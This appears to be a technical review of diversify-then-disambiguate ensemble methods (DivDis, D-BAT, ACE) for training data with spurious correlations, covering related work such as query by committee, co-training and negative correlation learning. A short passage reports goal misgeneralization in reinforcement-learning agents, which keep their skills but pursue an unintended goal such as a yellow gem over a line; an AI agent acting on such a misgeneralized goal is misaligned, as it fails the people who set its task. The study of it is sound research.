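# Diversify-then-disambiguate ensembles for underspecified training data

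## What underspecified training data is and how the two-stage procedure works

Training data is underspecified when several rules fit it equally well, so the data alone is not enough to determine which rule its designer intended. Diversify-then-disambiguate methods first train several predictors (functions from inputs to outputs) that all fit the labeled examples but give different answers on other inputs. They then use a little extra information, often a handful of labels, to choose one.

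Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, gave the approach its name and its running example. Take a collection of labeled photographs in which every cow stands on grass and every camel stands on sand. A classifier that looks at the animal gets every label right. So does a classifier that ignores the animal and looks at the ground. Testing both on held-out photographs from the same collection does not help, because those also show cows on grass and camels on sand. The two rules part ways only on combinations that the collection lacks:

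| Photograph | In the labeled data? | Animal rule | Ground rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | yes | cow | cow |
| Camel on sand | yes | camel | camel |
| Cow on sand | no | cow | camel |
| Camel on grass | no | camel | cow |

Real image classifiers can miss cows in unusual places. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) gave cow photographs to a commercial tagging service. It tagged a cow in an Alpine pasture as "cow" with 99% confidence, but its top five tags for a cow on a beach included water, beach and seashore, and not cow. In their main experiment, a classifier trained on wildlife-camera images from ten locations misclassified 8.1% of cropped animal pictures from those locations and 19.6% from new locations in the same region. Reliance on the background would produce that gap, though the lighting and the cameras also changed.

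### Source data, target data and the two kinds of feature

The labeled photographs are the source data, which every predictor must fit. The target data are unlabeled inputs, usually from the setting where the system will be used. In this example, they are photographs of cows and camels on all sorts of ground. The animal is the intended feature, the property of the input that the designer wants predictions to depend on. The ground is a spurious feature, because it predicts the label in the source data but not in the target data.

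The correlation is complete if the spurious feature predicts every source label, but in most real cases it is only partial. Doctors treat a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) with a chest drain, a thin tube that shows up on X-rays. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) found a drain in 80% of the pneumothorax cases in one test set. A classifier's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random diseased image above a random healthy one, was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. The patients without a drain are untreated, and their lives may depend on the diagnosis.

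The Waterbirds benchmark has the same structure in a cleaner form. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues made it by pasting cut-out birds onto photographs of land or water. According to *Just Train Twice* (2021), 95% of the waterbirds in the training set appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. A rule based only on the background would therefore score 95% on data like the training set and 0% on the mismatched birds. Average accuracy hides this failure, so researchers report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy on any group of test images that share a label and a spurious feature (four groups here). A standard network trained by Sagawa and colleagues averaged 97.3% on Waterbirds but got 60.0% on its worst group.

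When a correlation is incomplete, the source data contain some examples that break it. Waterbirds has 4,795 training images, and 56 of them show a waterbird on land. Sagawa and colleagues' own remedy, which trains the network to do well on the worst group instead of on average, needs those 56 images. Lee and colleagues removed them, along with the images of landbirds on water, to make the correlation complete. That left the remedy no minority examples to train on. The two-stage methods have the clearest purpose in this case.

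### The set of near-optimal predictors

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) gives the general statement of the problem. It defines a training pipeline as underspecified if it can return many predictors with equally strong performance on held-out data from the training distribution. One of its examples uses a textbook epidemic model, not a neural network, with transmission rate β and average infectious period D. Early infections grow at a rate of about β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only that difference. A β of 0.5 with a D of 5 days gives 0.3 per day, and so does a β of 0.4 with a D of 10 days. In the paper's simulation, pairs of values that fitted the early data equally well forecast peaks that were orders of magnitude apart.

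Lee and colleagues put the same idea into symbols. Let F be the set of functions that the network can represent, and let R(f) be the source risk of f, its average loss on the source distribution. For a small tolerance ε, the set of near-optimal predictors is

F_ε = { f in F : R(f) ≤ ε }.

The animal rule and the ground rule both belong to this set. More data from the source distribution can do little to distinguish the set's members, since they all make nearly the same predictions on that data.

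The method works only if the intended rule is in this set, and it sometimes isn't. D'Amour and colleagues discuss photographs of skin lesions on which doctors had drawn ink marks around suspected cancers. The doctors may have known things that the photographs don't show, in which case the predictor with the lowest source risk has to use the ink. A predictor that ignores the ink then has a higher risk, and a small ε excludes it. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure and distinguish it from underspecification. *Agree to Disagree* (Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues, 2022), which was developed at the same time as Lee and colleagues' method, explicitly assumes that some function is optimal on both the source and target data.

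For a neural network F_ε is far too large to search. Lee and colleagues cut it down with an unlabeled dataset D = {x₁, …, xₙ}, which in practice is the target data. They treat two predictors as the same if no input in D tells them apart:

f ~ g if f(x) = g(x) for every x in D.

This leaves a finite number of classes of predictors, at most 2ⁿ when there are two labels. Suppose D holds a cow on grass, a cow on sand and a camel on grass. Any predictor that fits the source data labels the first one a cow, so there are four possible patterns of predictions for the other two, each produced by a rule that fits every source label. The animal rule gives "cow, camel" and the ground rule gives "camel, cow". The pattern "cow, cow" comes from a rule that predicts "camel" only for a camel on sand, and "camel, camel" comes from a rule that predicts "cow" only for a cow on grass.

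The number of possible answer patterns is finite but can still be very large. With a thousand mismatched photographs, a flexible enough network could fit the source data and produce almost any pattern of answers on the thousand. Nearly all of those patterns would correspond to no rule a person would recognize, so a predictor can disagree with the ground rule without having learned anything about animals. Much of the design work in these methods goes into making the disagreement meaningful.

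### Simplicity bias, and why new random seeds are not enough

Ordinary training returns one member of F_ε. Neural networks tend to settle on the simplest rule that fits, a tendency known as simplicity bias. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates an extreme case using images that stack a handwritten digit from MNIST above an object photograph from CIFAR-10. In one class the digit was always a zero and the object a car; in the other, a one and a truck. Either half is enough to determine the label, and one network reached 95.4% accuracy from the photographs alone. But all four architectures trained on the stacked images relied entirely on the digit, and shuffling the photographs among the test images hardly changed their outputs.

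The networks kept this preference even when it lowered their accuracy. On synthetic data where one simple feature allowed 95% accuracy and several complex ones allowed 100%, the networks used the simple feature and stayed at about 95%.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer an account of when a network should switch rules. They model training as a search for the shortest description of the labels. The total length is the number of bits needed to write down the rule, L, plus N × K, where N is the number of training examples and K is the average number of extra bits per label that the rule's mispredictions cost. The complex intended rule then beats the simple spurious one when

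N × (K_spurious − K_intended) > L_intended − L_spurious.

On a benchmark of colored digits, networks changed which feature they used roughly as this trade-off predicts. Under complete correlation, both rules predict every source label, so both K terms are zero and the left side of the formula is zero for every N. The simpler rule therefore wins regardless of the amount of source data.

The strength of the bias and the feature it favors depend on the set-up. Earlier work reviewed in *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) found that a network's choice of feature depends jointly on how reliably the feature indicates the label and how easily the network can extract it from the input. The choice also depends on the optimizer, the algorithm that updates the weights. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares standard stochastic gradient descent with a newer optimizer, Muon, on images of digits that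 carry a spurious pixel. Gradient descent did better when the pixel was faint, because the digit was then the dominant feature, and Muon did better when the pixel was bright. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) changed the training procedure and overcame spurious correlations in simple settings. In language modeling, however, several ways of diversifying an ensemble did no better than using different random seeds.

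Training the same network several times from different random seeds can fail to produce networks that learn different rules. When Shah and colleagues tried this on their datasets, the resulting ensembles still ignored every complex feature. Lee and colleagues got a similar result on the complete-correlation version of Waterbirds, where an ordinary ensemble of two had a worst-group accuracy of 34.8%. Using target labels to pick the better member raised this only to 36.0%, because selection can't help when neither member has learned to recognize the bird. The same selection step reached 82.4% when the two predictors had been trained to disagree.

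Seeds can still matter when test images differ from the training images. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of one image classifier that differed only in the seed. On the ordinary test set, their accuracies were all close to 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, the standard deviation was 2.4 points. The most likely way to reconcile this with Shah and colleagues' result is that the seed can affect which of several similarly difficult features a model learns, but a model always learns a feature that is much easier than the alternatives. Cows on grass are probably an example of the second case.

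### The two stages

The procedure of Lee and colleagues goes as follows.

1. Gather labeled source data and a set of unlabeled target inputs, some of which break the correlation.
2. Diversify: train several predictors at once. Each must get the source labels right, and an added term in the loss function pushes their answers apart on the target inputs.
3. Disambiguate: find the target inputs on which the predictors disagree most, and ask a person for the true labels of a few.
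4. Keep the predictor that gets the most of those labels right.

In the running example, suppose one predictor relies on the ground, so it labels a cow in the desert a camel. A second predictor can differ from it there only by predicting "cow", and it must still classify the cows on grass and the camels on sand correctly. The most natural feature left for it to use is the animal. The true label of a single desert cow is then enough to choose between the two predictors.

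The last two steps need outside information, since neither the source labels nor the unlabeled photographs favor one rule over the other. This information could be a label, or a person could look at which part of an image each predictor responds to and pick the one that responds to the animal. Pagliardini and colleagues also allow averaging the predictors instead of choosing one, which gives an uncertain answer wherever the predictors disagree.

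Anyone who wants to use the method has five decisions to make, and they interact:

- The training objective. It has to define disagreement in a way that a predictor cannot satisfy by merely flipping another's answers.
- The unlabeled inputs. If every target photograph shows a cow on grass or a camel on sand, there is nothing useful to disagree about.
- The network. Lee and colleagues use heads, predictors that share most of one network (the backbone) and have only their own last layer or layers. Pagliardini and colleagues train separate models, one after another.
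- The number of predictors. Two are enough for two rules, but real data may fit many more, and the intended one has to be among those trained.
- The way of selecting one: by labels, and if so which and how many, or by human inspection.

### The same problem in an agent's goal

Reinforcement learning trains an agent to act by rewarding it, and the rewards can be as ambiguous as the labels on the cow photographs. When two goals earn the same reward in training, the agent may keep its skills in a new situation but pursue the goal that wasn't intended, which is called goal misgeneralization. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, and they draw the parallel with unreliable features in classifiers. In one demonstration, an agent in the video game CoinRun runs past the coin it should collect. In another experiment,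 they trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, so "go to the yellow thing" and "go to the line" earned identical rewards. When they then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it went for the gem 89% of the time. Brown and Young (2026) ran a similar test in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* with maze agents trained on objects of a fixed color and shape, and those agents mostly favored shape over color.

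## Earlier methods that used disagreement between predictors

Researchers compared the answers of several predictors long before Lee and colleagues' method. Query by committee uses disagreement to find inputs worth labeling. Co-training uses agreement to label examples that no person has labeled. Negative correlation learning makes predictors disagree so that their average is more accurate. None of these methods was meant to pick the intended rule from several that fit the training data, and parts of them do harm if applied to that task unchanged.

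### Finding questions: query by committee

Unlabeled inputs are often cheap and labels expensive, so it pays to label only the informative inputs. Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky (1992), in *Query by Committee*, proposed choosing them by disagreement. Their starting point is the version space, the set of all rules that get every label so far right. It corresponds to Lee and colleagues' set F_ε with the tolerance at zero. Freund, Seung and colleagues (1997), in *Selective Sampling Using the Query by Committee Algorithm*, analyzed a version with two members:

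1. Draw an unlabeled input at random.
2. Draw two rules at random from the version space and compare their labels for that input.
3. If the labels match, discard the input. If they differ, get the true label and remove every rule that gets it wrong from the version space.
4. Stop after a long enough run of discarded inputs, and predict with a random rule from the version space that remains.

A simple example shows how many labels this can save. Suppose an input x is positive if it is at least w, an unknown threshold between 0 and 1. The labels so far confine w to an interval, and a threshold drawn at random from that interval errs with probability equal to one third of the interval's length. Ten labels at successive midpoints shrink the interval to 1/1024, for an error of about 0.03%. Most random inputs fall outside the interval, where the label is already known, so labeling them doesn't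 narrow it. After n random labels the expected error is 2/(3(n + 2)), which is 5.6% for ten labels and still 0.07% for a thousand.

Seung and colleagues used methods from statistical physics to find the same contrast for perceptrons, classifiers with a single flat boundary. Freund and colleagues then proved a general theorem. Suppose that the class of rules has a finite VC dimension d (a measure of how many different labelings the class can produce), and that each query yields at least g bits of information on average, whatever the earlier answers were. With high probability, the algorithm then reaches error ε with a number of unlabeled inputs that grows roughly as 1/ε and a number of labels that grows only as

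((d + 1) / g) × log(1/ε).

The error therefore falls exponentially with the number of labels. Under this bound, reducing the error from 1% to 0.01% takes a hundred times as many unlabeled inputs, or somewhat more, but fewer than twice as many labels.

In the proof, the labels of m random inputs together carry at most about (d + 1) log(m/d) bits, which grows very slowly with m. Each query provides at least g bits, so queries must become rarer as the algorithm proceeds, and eventually a long run of inputs produces no disagreement. Such a run is good evidence that the error is low, because the true rule is a random member of the version space, and so two random members disagree with each other exactly as often as one of them disagrees with the true rule.

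The result holds only if the labels are free of noise, the true rule belongs to the class, and the learner can sample from the version space and knows, to within a constant factor, the prior distribution the rule was drawn from. The minimum information g is also hard to establish. Freund and colleagues proved a lower bound of 0.672 bits for an idealized problem with flat boundaries, in any number of dimensions. Their lower bound for perceptrons is positive but shrinks exponentially with the dimension. They left open the cases where labels are noisy or no rule in the class is right.

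For underspecified data, the sampling condition fails worst. Shah and colleagues' ensembles showed that neural networks trained from different seeds are not a fair sample of the rules that fit the data. If both committee members classify by the ground, they both label a cow in the desert as a camel, and step 3 discards the one photograph that would have revealed the error. The diversify stage can be understood as a repair for this, since it adds rules to the committee that ordinary training would almost never produce.

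Query by committee also differs in that it redraws its members after every label, so no particular member matters and the intended rule need not be among the first two. Lee and colleagues train their predictors once and can use the labels only to choose among them.

Freund and colleagues also give a reason to draw the queries from real data. Suppose a learner must find two separate thresholds, and each input tests only one of them. The possible pairs of values form a rectangle. A learner that keeps halving the rectangle in the same direction gains a full bit each time but learns nothing about the other threshold, so its error never falls below a constant. Choosing from a random stream of inputs avoids this, because inputs that test the neglected threshold keep arriving. It also avoids a problem that Freund and colleagues recount from Baum and Lang's work on handwriting recognition, where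 the algorithm constructed its own queries and many of the images contained no recognizable character.

### Checking labels: co-training

Blum and Mitchell (1998), in *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, used agreement between predictors to make up for missing labels. Each input has two parts, called views. For a web page, one view is the text on the page and the other is the text of the links that point to it. They assume that each view is enough to determine the label, so some rule f₁ on the first view and some rule f₂ on the second both give the correct label for every input that can occur. If a candidate pair of rules, one for each view, disagrees on an unlabeled page, at least one of the two is wrong, so the learner can reject the pair without knowing the page's label.

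In their experiment, the task was to recognize the home pages of university courses among 1,051 pages from four computer science departments. The procedure began with 12 labeled pages and ran for 30 rounds:

1. Train one classifier on the page text and another on the link text, using the labeled pages.
2. Let each classifier pick, from a small pool of unlabeled pages, the one page it most confidently labels as a course page and the three it most confidently labels as something else.
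3. Add those pages to the labeled set with the labels the classifiers gave them, refill the pool and repeat.

The combined classifier's error fell from 11.1% to 5.0%, averaged over five random splits. The page classifier's error fell from 12.9% to 6.2%, but the link classifier's fell only from 12.4% to 11.6%. Always answering "not a course page" gives an error of 22%. The experiment covered one dataset and one target, and Blum and Mitchell presented the results as preliminary.

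Their theorem needs a further assumption, conditional independence. Once the label y is known, one view must carry no more information about the other:

P(x₁ | x₂, y) = P(x₁ | y).

The assumption makes one classifier's mistakes harmless to the other. If the link classifier mislabels some course pages, and those pages have the same mix of page text as other course pages, the wrong labels act as random noise for the page classifier. A learning algorithm that tolerates random noise can average them out. Blum and Mitchell prove that, for any class of rules learnable under such noise, unlabeled data are then enough to turn an initial predictor only slightly better than chance into an accurate one.

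Under conditional independence, only four labelings keep the two views in perfect agreement: the correct one, its reverse, all positive and all negative. The unlabeled data would then nearly determine the classes by themselves. Blum and Mitchell take this as a sign that the independence assumption is less plausible than it first appears.

The sufficiency assumption fails for the cow photographs. If one classifier sees only the animal and the other sees only the ground, each view determines the label on the source data. But when the unlabeled photographs include a cow in the desert, the ground classifier confidently classifies it as a camel. Co-training adds the photograph to the labeled set with that label, and the animal classifier then trains on it.

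Agreement is a useful check only if both predictors are right. If one follows a spurious feature, forcing them to agree spreads its error to the other. Lee and colleagues instead use unlabeled data to make the predictors disagree. Their loss also involves a form of statistical independence (low mutual information between the predictors' answers), but its purpose is to make the predictors differ.

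### Improving an average: the ambiguity decomposition and negative correlation learning

An average of several predictions is often more accurate than the predictions themselves, and for numerical predictions a short formula gives the exact benefit. Krogh and Vedelsby (1995), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, derived it. Let f₁, …, f_M be the members' predictions for one input, f̄ their average and y the true value. Then

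(f̄ − y)² = average of (fᵢ − y)² − average of (fᵢ − f̄)².

The last term is the ambiguity, the spread of the members around their own average. Suppose that the true value is 10 and there are two members:

| Predictions | Average | Members' mean squared error | Ambiguity | Squared error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 11 | 9 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 13 and 11 | 12 | 5 | 1 | 4 |

The members are equally accurate in both rows, but their errors have opposite signs and partly cancel only in the top row.

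The true value does not appear in the ambiguity term, so unlabeled inputs are enough to measure ambiguity. Krogh and Vedelsby used this to choose which inputs to label, in a version of query by committee for numerical outputs. They trained five networks to learn a square wave, at each step adding the label of whichever of 800 random inputs had the highest ambiguity. These networks learned the function substantially better than networks given random examples. High ambiguity guarantees a high average error among the members, since the left side of the formula cannot be negative. But an ensemble can have low ambiguity and still be wrong, as when all its members rely on the ground to classify the desert cow.

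If spread helps the average, training can reward it. That is the idea of negative correlation learning, which Liu and Yao (1999), in *Ensemble Learning via Negative Correlation*, applied to networks trained simultaneously. Brown, Wyatt and Tiňo (2005), in *Managing Diversity in Regression Ensembles*, set out the method and its history. Rosen had trained networks one after another in 1996, penalizing each for errors that correlated with those of its predecessors. Liu and Yao's version gives member i the loss

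eᵢ = ½(fᵢ − y)² + λpᵢ, where pᵢ = (fᵢ − f̄) × Σ_{j≠i} (fⱼ − f̄).

Deviations from an average add up to zero, so the sum over the other members equals −(fᵢ − f̄) and the penalty simplifies to

pᵢ = −(fᵢ − f̄)².

This is the member's contribution to the ambiguity with a minus sign, so a member lowers its loss by moving away from the average. Brown and colleagues show that the update Liu and Yao used follows the gradient

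(fᵢ − y) − λ(fᵢ − f̄).

At λ = 0, each network trains independently. At λ = 1, the fᵢ terms cancel and every member gets the same gradient, f̄ − y, so the ensemble trains as a single model.

Suppose again that the predictions are 7 and 11 and the true value is 10. At λ = 0, training raises the 7 and lowers the 11 until both are 10. At λ = 1, both gradients are 9 − 10 = −1, so training raises both predictions, even though 11 is already too high. If the outputs can move freely and at the same speed, they stop at 8 and 12, where the average is correct but each member is wrong by 2.

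Averaging the two loses no accuracy, but keeping only one leaves an error of 2. If the aim is to select one member, each must be accurate by itself wherever labels exist, and members should disagree only where the labels don't determine the answer.

Setting λ below 1 does not adapt the method to underspecified data. Training on that one example then settles only when both networks predict 10, and networks flexible enough to fit every label end up agreeing on every training example. Liu and Yao's penalty is computed only on the labeled examples, so when animal and ground are completely correlated there, it is zero both for an ensemble with one animal rule and one ground rule and for an ensemble with two copies of the ground rule.

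The method often works for its original purpose. On a dataset of chemical compounds, Brown and colleagues measured a test error of 0.587 for twelve networks trained this way and 0.769 for twelve trained separately. The gains were largest for big ensembles of small networks. Two standard ensemble methods, bagging and boosting, did better on a dataset of Boston house prices. *Regularized Negative Correlation Learning for Neural Network Ensembles* (Chen and Yao, 2009) traces the method's tendency to fit noise to the λ = 1 case, where training minimizes only the ensemble's average error. *Deep Negative Correlation Classification* (Zhang, Hou and Liu, 2024) extends the approach to deep classifiers, including classifiers that share a backbone.

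### Learner collusion

With deep networks, training the members jointly at λ = 1 gives worse results than training each one separately, even though it directly minimizes the error of the average, which is what an ensemble's user cares about. *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* (Jeffares, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared the two methods on ImageNet, a large image classification benchmark, using eight architectures. Separate training was more accurate for all eight, by 4 to 14 percentage points. For example, an ensemble of five ResNet-18 networks reached 68.1% accuracy when trained separately and 62.7% when trained jointly.

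To find the cause, they extended the ambiguity decomposition to other losses by defining diversity as the members' average loss minus the loss of the ensemble. They then trained on

average member loss − β × diversity,

where β = 0 is separate training and β = 1 is joint training. Near β = 1 the members can inflate their diversity without learning anything different. One network adds 100 to all of its predictions and another subtracts 100. The average is unchanged, the measured diversity is enormous and both networks are useless alone. Jeffares and colleagues call this learner collusion, though it takes no coordination beyond a shared loss. Above β = 1 the loss has no lower bound, because the diversity term can grow faster than the members' errors.

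Three tests on tabular regression data supported this explanation:

- Diversity stayed low for most values of β and shot up as β approached 1, often far beyond the squared error of the ensemble itself.
- Subtracting from each member its constant offset from the ensemble's average typically removed around half of the diversity at β = 1. This correction leaves the ensemble's predictions unchanged.
- Dropping a random 20% to 60% of the members raised the test error sharply near β = 1 and had little effect elsewhere, as one would expect if members relied on each other to cancel their errors.

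The apparent diversity did not carry over to new data. The jointly trained ensembles had a clearly larger gap between training and test loss on the image datasets CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The offset test detects only the simplest form of collusion, so probably more than half of the apparent diversity was artificial.

The result is relevant to the diversify stage, which also rewards disagreement. Lee and colleagues require each predictor to fit the source labels by itself, which prevents collusion on labeled data because an offset would increase both predictors' loss. This requirement doesn't prevent collusion on the unlabeled target inputs, so high disagreement there is weak evidence that two predictors have learned different features.

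### Locally independent ensembles

Ross, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *Ensembles of Locally Independent Prediction Models*, moved diversity away from the training points. They observed that different predictions on the training set do not imply different predictions once the inputs shift slightly. Their method lets members give the same answer at a training point and asks that they respond differently to small changes around it. Two models are locally independent at x if a small random change to x alters their outputs in uncorrelated ways. For very small Gaussian changes, the correlation equals the cosine of the angle between the models' input gradients (the vectors of each output's sensitivity to each input variable). The training loss therefore adds a penalty for each pair of members,

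cos²(∇fᵢ(x), ∇fⱼ(x)),

averaged over the training inputs, to the members' ordinary losses.

Suppose that an input has two numbers, an animal score a and a ground score b, and that a = b in every training example. The rules f = a and g = b give identical outputs on the training data, so their ambiguity there is zero. Their gradients, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are perpendicular, so the cosine penalty is zero too. For two copies of g the penalty is 1, its maximum. Unlike Liu and Yao's penalty, the cosine penalty therefore differs between an ensemble of f and g and an ensemble of two copies of g under complete correlation, and computing it requires no target data. Ross and colleagues still wanted a better combined prediction, and they found the method most helpful when training data were scarce or the test inputs had shifted.

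It is less clear how well this works on photographs, where the input variables are pixels. Two networks that both rely on the ground can have perpendicular gradients if they respond to different patches of grass. A photograph of a cow in the desert is also very different from any training photograph, and gradients at the training points only describe how a network behaves near those points. Lee et al. and Pagliardini et al. measure disagreement on the desert photographs themselves, so they must first obtain such photographs.

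## Choosing the training objective that makes predictors disagree

The three objectives in this section all add a weighted disagreement term to the predictors' ordinary source losses. They differ in what counts as disagreement:

- DivDis (short for Diversify and Disambiguate), the method of Lee and colleagues, makes the predictors' answers statistically independent.
- D-BAT (Diversity-By-disAgreement Training), the method of Pagliardini and colleagues, makes them opposite.
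- ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), from Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, makes them opposite on a chosen share of the target data and leaves the rest alone.

A small example is enough to compare them. Describe each photograph by two binary features: c is 1 for a cow and 0 for a camel, and s is 1 for grass and 0 for sand. In the source data c = s, both kinds of photograph are equally common, and the label is 1 for "cow". In the target data all four combinations are equally common. The first predictor uses s. The second must fit the source labels, which again leaves four possible rules:

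| Second predictor | Target photographs on which it disagrees with the first | Mutual information with the first |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the first (uses s) | 0% | 0.693 |
| Answers "cow" only for a cow on grass | 25% | 0.216 |
| Answers "camel" only for a camel on sand | 25% | 0.216 |
| Uses c | 50% | 0 |

### DivDis: independent answers

Mutual information, the last column of the table, measures how much one predictor's answer reveals about the other's. For predictors i and j it is

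I(i, j) = Σ_{a,b} p(a, b) × ln[ p(a, b) / (p_i(a) × p_j(b)) ],

where p(a, b) is the share of target inputs on which i answers a and j answers b, and p_i(a) is the share on which i answers a. When the second predictor uses c, each of the four answer pairs has a share of 1/4, which equals 1/2 × 1/2, so every logarithm is zero. When it copies s, only the pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1) occur, each with a share of 1/2, and the sum is ln 2 ≈ 0.693.

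The full DivDis objective is

Σ_i (source cross-entropy of head i) + λ₁ × Σ_{pairs} I(i, j) + λ₂ × Σ_i KL(p_i ‖ p₀).

The last term keeps each head's label frequencies on the target data near a prior p₀ that the user chooses, such as the label frequencies in the source data. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the head's frequencies are from the prior.

Simply rewarding different answers can produce two predictors that use the same feature. Lee and colleagues consider a predictor that does this by giving the exact opposite of another's answer on every target input. The mutual information between the two is 0.693, the maximum, just as it would be for identical predictors, because either one's answer determines the other's. In the cow example, the source labels exclude such a predictor, since half of the target photographs look like source photographs. But real target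 images often come from another camera or hospital, and a network that can tell source and target images apart could use the ground in both sets and flip its answer in one of them.

Pagliardini and colleagues base an objection on the same property. They classify points in a square, where a horizontal and a vertical boundary both fit the source data, and draw the target points only from the two mismatched quadrants. The two boundaries give opposite answers on all of these target points, so their mutual information is at its maximum, and minimizing it leads to a diagonal boundary that blends the two features. This result is correct for that target set, but in Lee and colleagues' version of the task the target points cover all four quadrants, and the horizontal and vertical boundaries are independent. Independence is a good goal only if the two rules are close to independent on the target data.

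The label-frequency term discourages a head from giving the same answer for every target input. Such a head would be independent of all other heads, so its mutual information with them would be zero. In Lee and colleagues' experiments with complete correlation, removing the term lowered worst-group accuracy by four to five points on Waterbirds and on a language task, but made little difference on two tasks with photographs of faces. The prior does not have to be accurate. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was still close to 80% with a setting of 0.1.

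The program estimates the shares from one batch of target inputs by averaging products of the heads' predicted probabilities. The estimate is noisy when the batch is small. If two binary predictors are independent, their mutual information is zero, but the estimate from a batch of n definite answers averages roughly 1/(2n), which is 0.06 for a batch of 8 and 0.008 for a batch of 64. Pagliardini and colleagues criticize mutual information for needing large batches. A modest batch is enough for two labels, but with 65 labels p(a, b) has 4,225 entries, far too many to estimate from an ordinary batch.

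Because mutual information is computed from the heads' probabilities, heads can also lower it by becoming less sure. Suppose the second head is certain on the matched photographs and gives each label 50% on the mismatched ones. The mutual information is then 0.131, which is about four fifths of the way from its value for a copy of s to its value for the animal rule, even though the head has chosen neither feature. Daniels and colleagues criticize DivDis for having no term that rewards confidence. They report that its heads, taken together, were relatively poor at matching the two human concepts on realistic datasets.

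DivDis trains all the heads at once. On a simple two-dimensional task, Lee and colleagues saw the source loss fall first. During this phase, both heads learned nearly the same function and their mutual information rose. After about 100 steps, the mutual information began to fall and the two functions diverged.

### D-BAT: opposite answers, from a worst-case bound

Pagliardini and colleagues derive their objective from the question of how wrong a trained predictor h₁ could be on the target data. Let H be the set of predictors with the lowest possible source loss, and let L(h₁, h) be the average loss of h₁ on the target data if h supplied the labels. Under their assumption that some member of H is also optimal on the target data, the loss of h₁ cannot exceed its loss under the worst candidate:

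L(h₁, truth) ≤ max over h₂ in H of L(h₁, h₂).

The right side contains no target labels, so unlabeled inputs are enough to estimate it. The h₂ that attains the maximum fits the source data and otherwise disagrees with h₁ as much as possible. In the cow example, the predictor that uses s would be wrong on 25% of the target photographs if either of the two mixed rules were correct, and on 50% if the animal rule were correct. The worst case is therefore 50%, and the h₂ that attains it is the animal rule.

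The argument supports spreading the predictors out, so that the correct rule is less likely to be far from all of them. The bound does not show that the worst-case rule is correct. One of the mixed rules could be correct instead, and then both trained predictors would be wrong on a quarter of the target data.

Two changes turn the bound into a loss. The source loss replaces the strict requirement that h₂ belong to H, and a penalty on agreement replaces the maximum. For binary labels the second predictor minimizes

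(source loss of h₂) + α × average over target inputs of −ln[ p₁(0)p₂(1) + p₁(1)p₂(0) ],

where p₁(0) is the probability that the first predictor gives to label 0, and so on. The bracket is the chance that the two labels differ if each predictor draws its label at random from its own probabilities. Suppose that both have a confidence of 0.9. If they favor opposite labels, the bracket is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 and the loss on that input is about 0.20. If they favor the same label, the bracket is 0.18 and the loss is about 1.71. Averaged over the four combinations, a copy of s scores 1.71, either mixed rule 1.34 and the animal rule 0.96.

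Opposite answers on every photograph would score 0.20, but on the matched photographs they would contradict the source labels. The weight α decides how this conflict comes out. Assume that the first predictor is certain, and let q be the probability that the second gives to the correct label of a cow on grass. Such photographs make up half of the source data and a quarter of the target data, so their part of the loss is

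−½ ln q − (α/4) ln(1 − q),

which is lowest at q = 2/(2 + α). With α = 1 the second predictor is right about the source photographs but only 67% confident. With α = 0.1 it is 95% confident, and with any α above 2 it gets them wrong.

This agrees with Pagliardini and colleagues' advice to use a smaller α when the target data resemble the source data. They also found that larger networks needed a smaller α. They think this is because a large network can easily find ways to disagree on the target data without using a different feature on the source data. Their α values ranged from 10⁻⁶ to 1.

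For more than two labels, D-BAT sorts the labels into two bins, one holding a single class k and the other holding all the rest:

−ln[ p₁(k)(1 − p₂(k)) + (1 − p₁(k))p₂(k) ].

The class k can be the one that either predictor rates most probable. Suppose the first predictor gives cow, camel and horse probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and the second gives 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. The loss is 0.39 if k is cow, the first predictor's top class, and 0.42 if k is camel, the second's. Pagliardini and colleagues found that both choices worked well. They used the new predictor's top class because the program then has to form the bins only once per input, however many earlier predictors there are.

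### Training together or one after another

D-BAT trains its models in sequence. The first minimizes only the ordinary source loss. Each later model is also penalized for agreeing with the models already trained, with the penalty averaged over all of them. Pagliardini and colleagues also derived a version that trains two models at once. It sometimes worked, but they found it unstable, and it tended to produce two fairly complicated predictors and lose the simple one that ordinary training finds. They prefer to keep the simple predictor because nobody knows beforehand whether the simplest feature is spurious.

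Training in sequence works best if the first model has learned one feature cleanly. If it has instead learned to answer "cow" only for a cow on grass, the rule that fits the source data and disagrees with it most answers "camel" only for a camel on sand. These two mixed rules differ on every mismatched photograph, just as the animal rule and the ground rule do, but neither is the intended rule. If the first model is undecided on the mismatched photographs, with p₁(0) = p₁(1) = 0.5, the bracket equals 0.5 whatever the second model answers, so the agreement penalty doesn't favor either answer.

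Daniels and colleagues make this criticism in general terms and report that D-BAT did poorly on datasets without a strong bias toward one concept. In their comparison, however, each D-BAT model trained for only half the epochs and with half the batch size, which may explain part of the gap. For photographs where the ground is much easier to learn than the animal, the first model will probably classify by the ground alone, so the problem won't arise.

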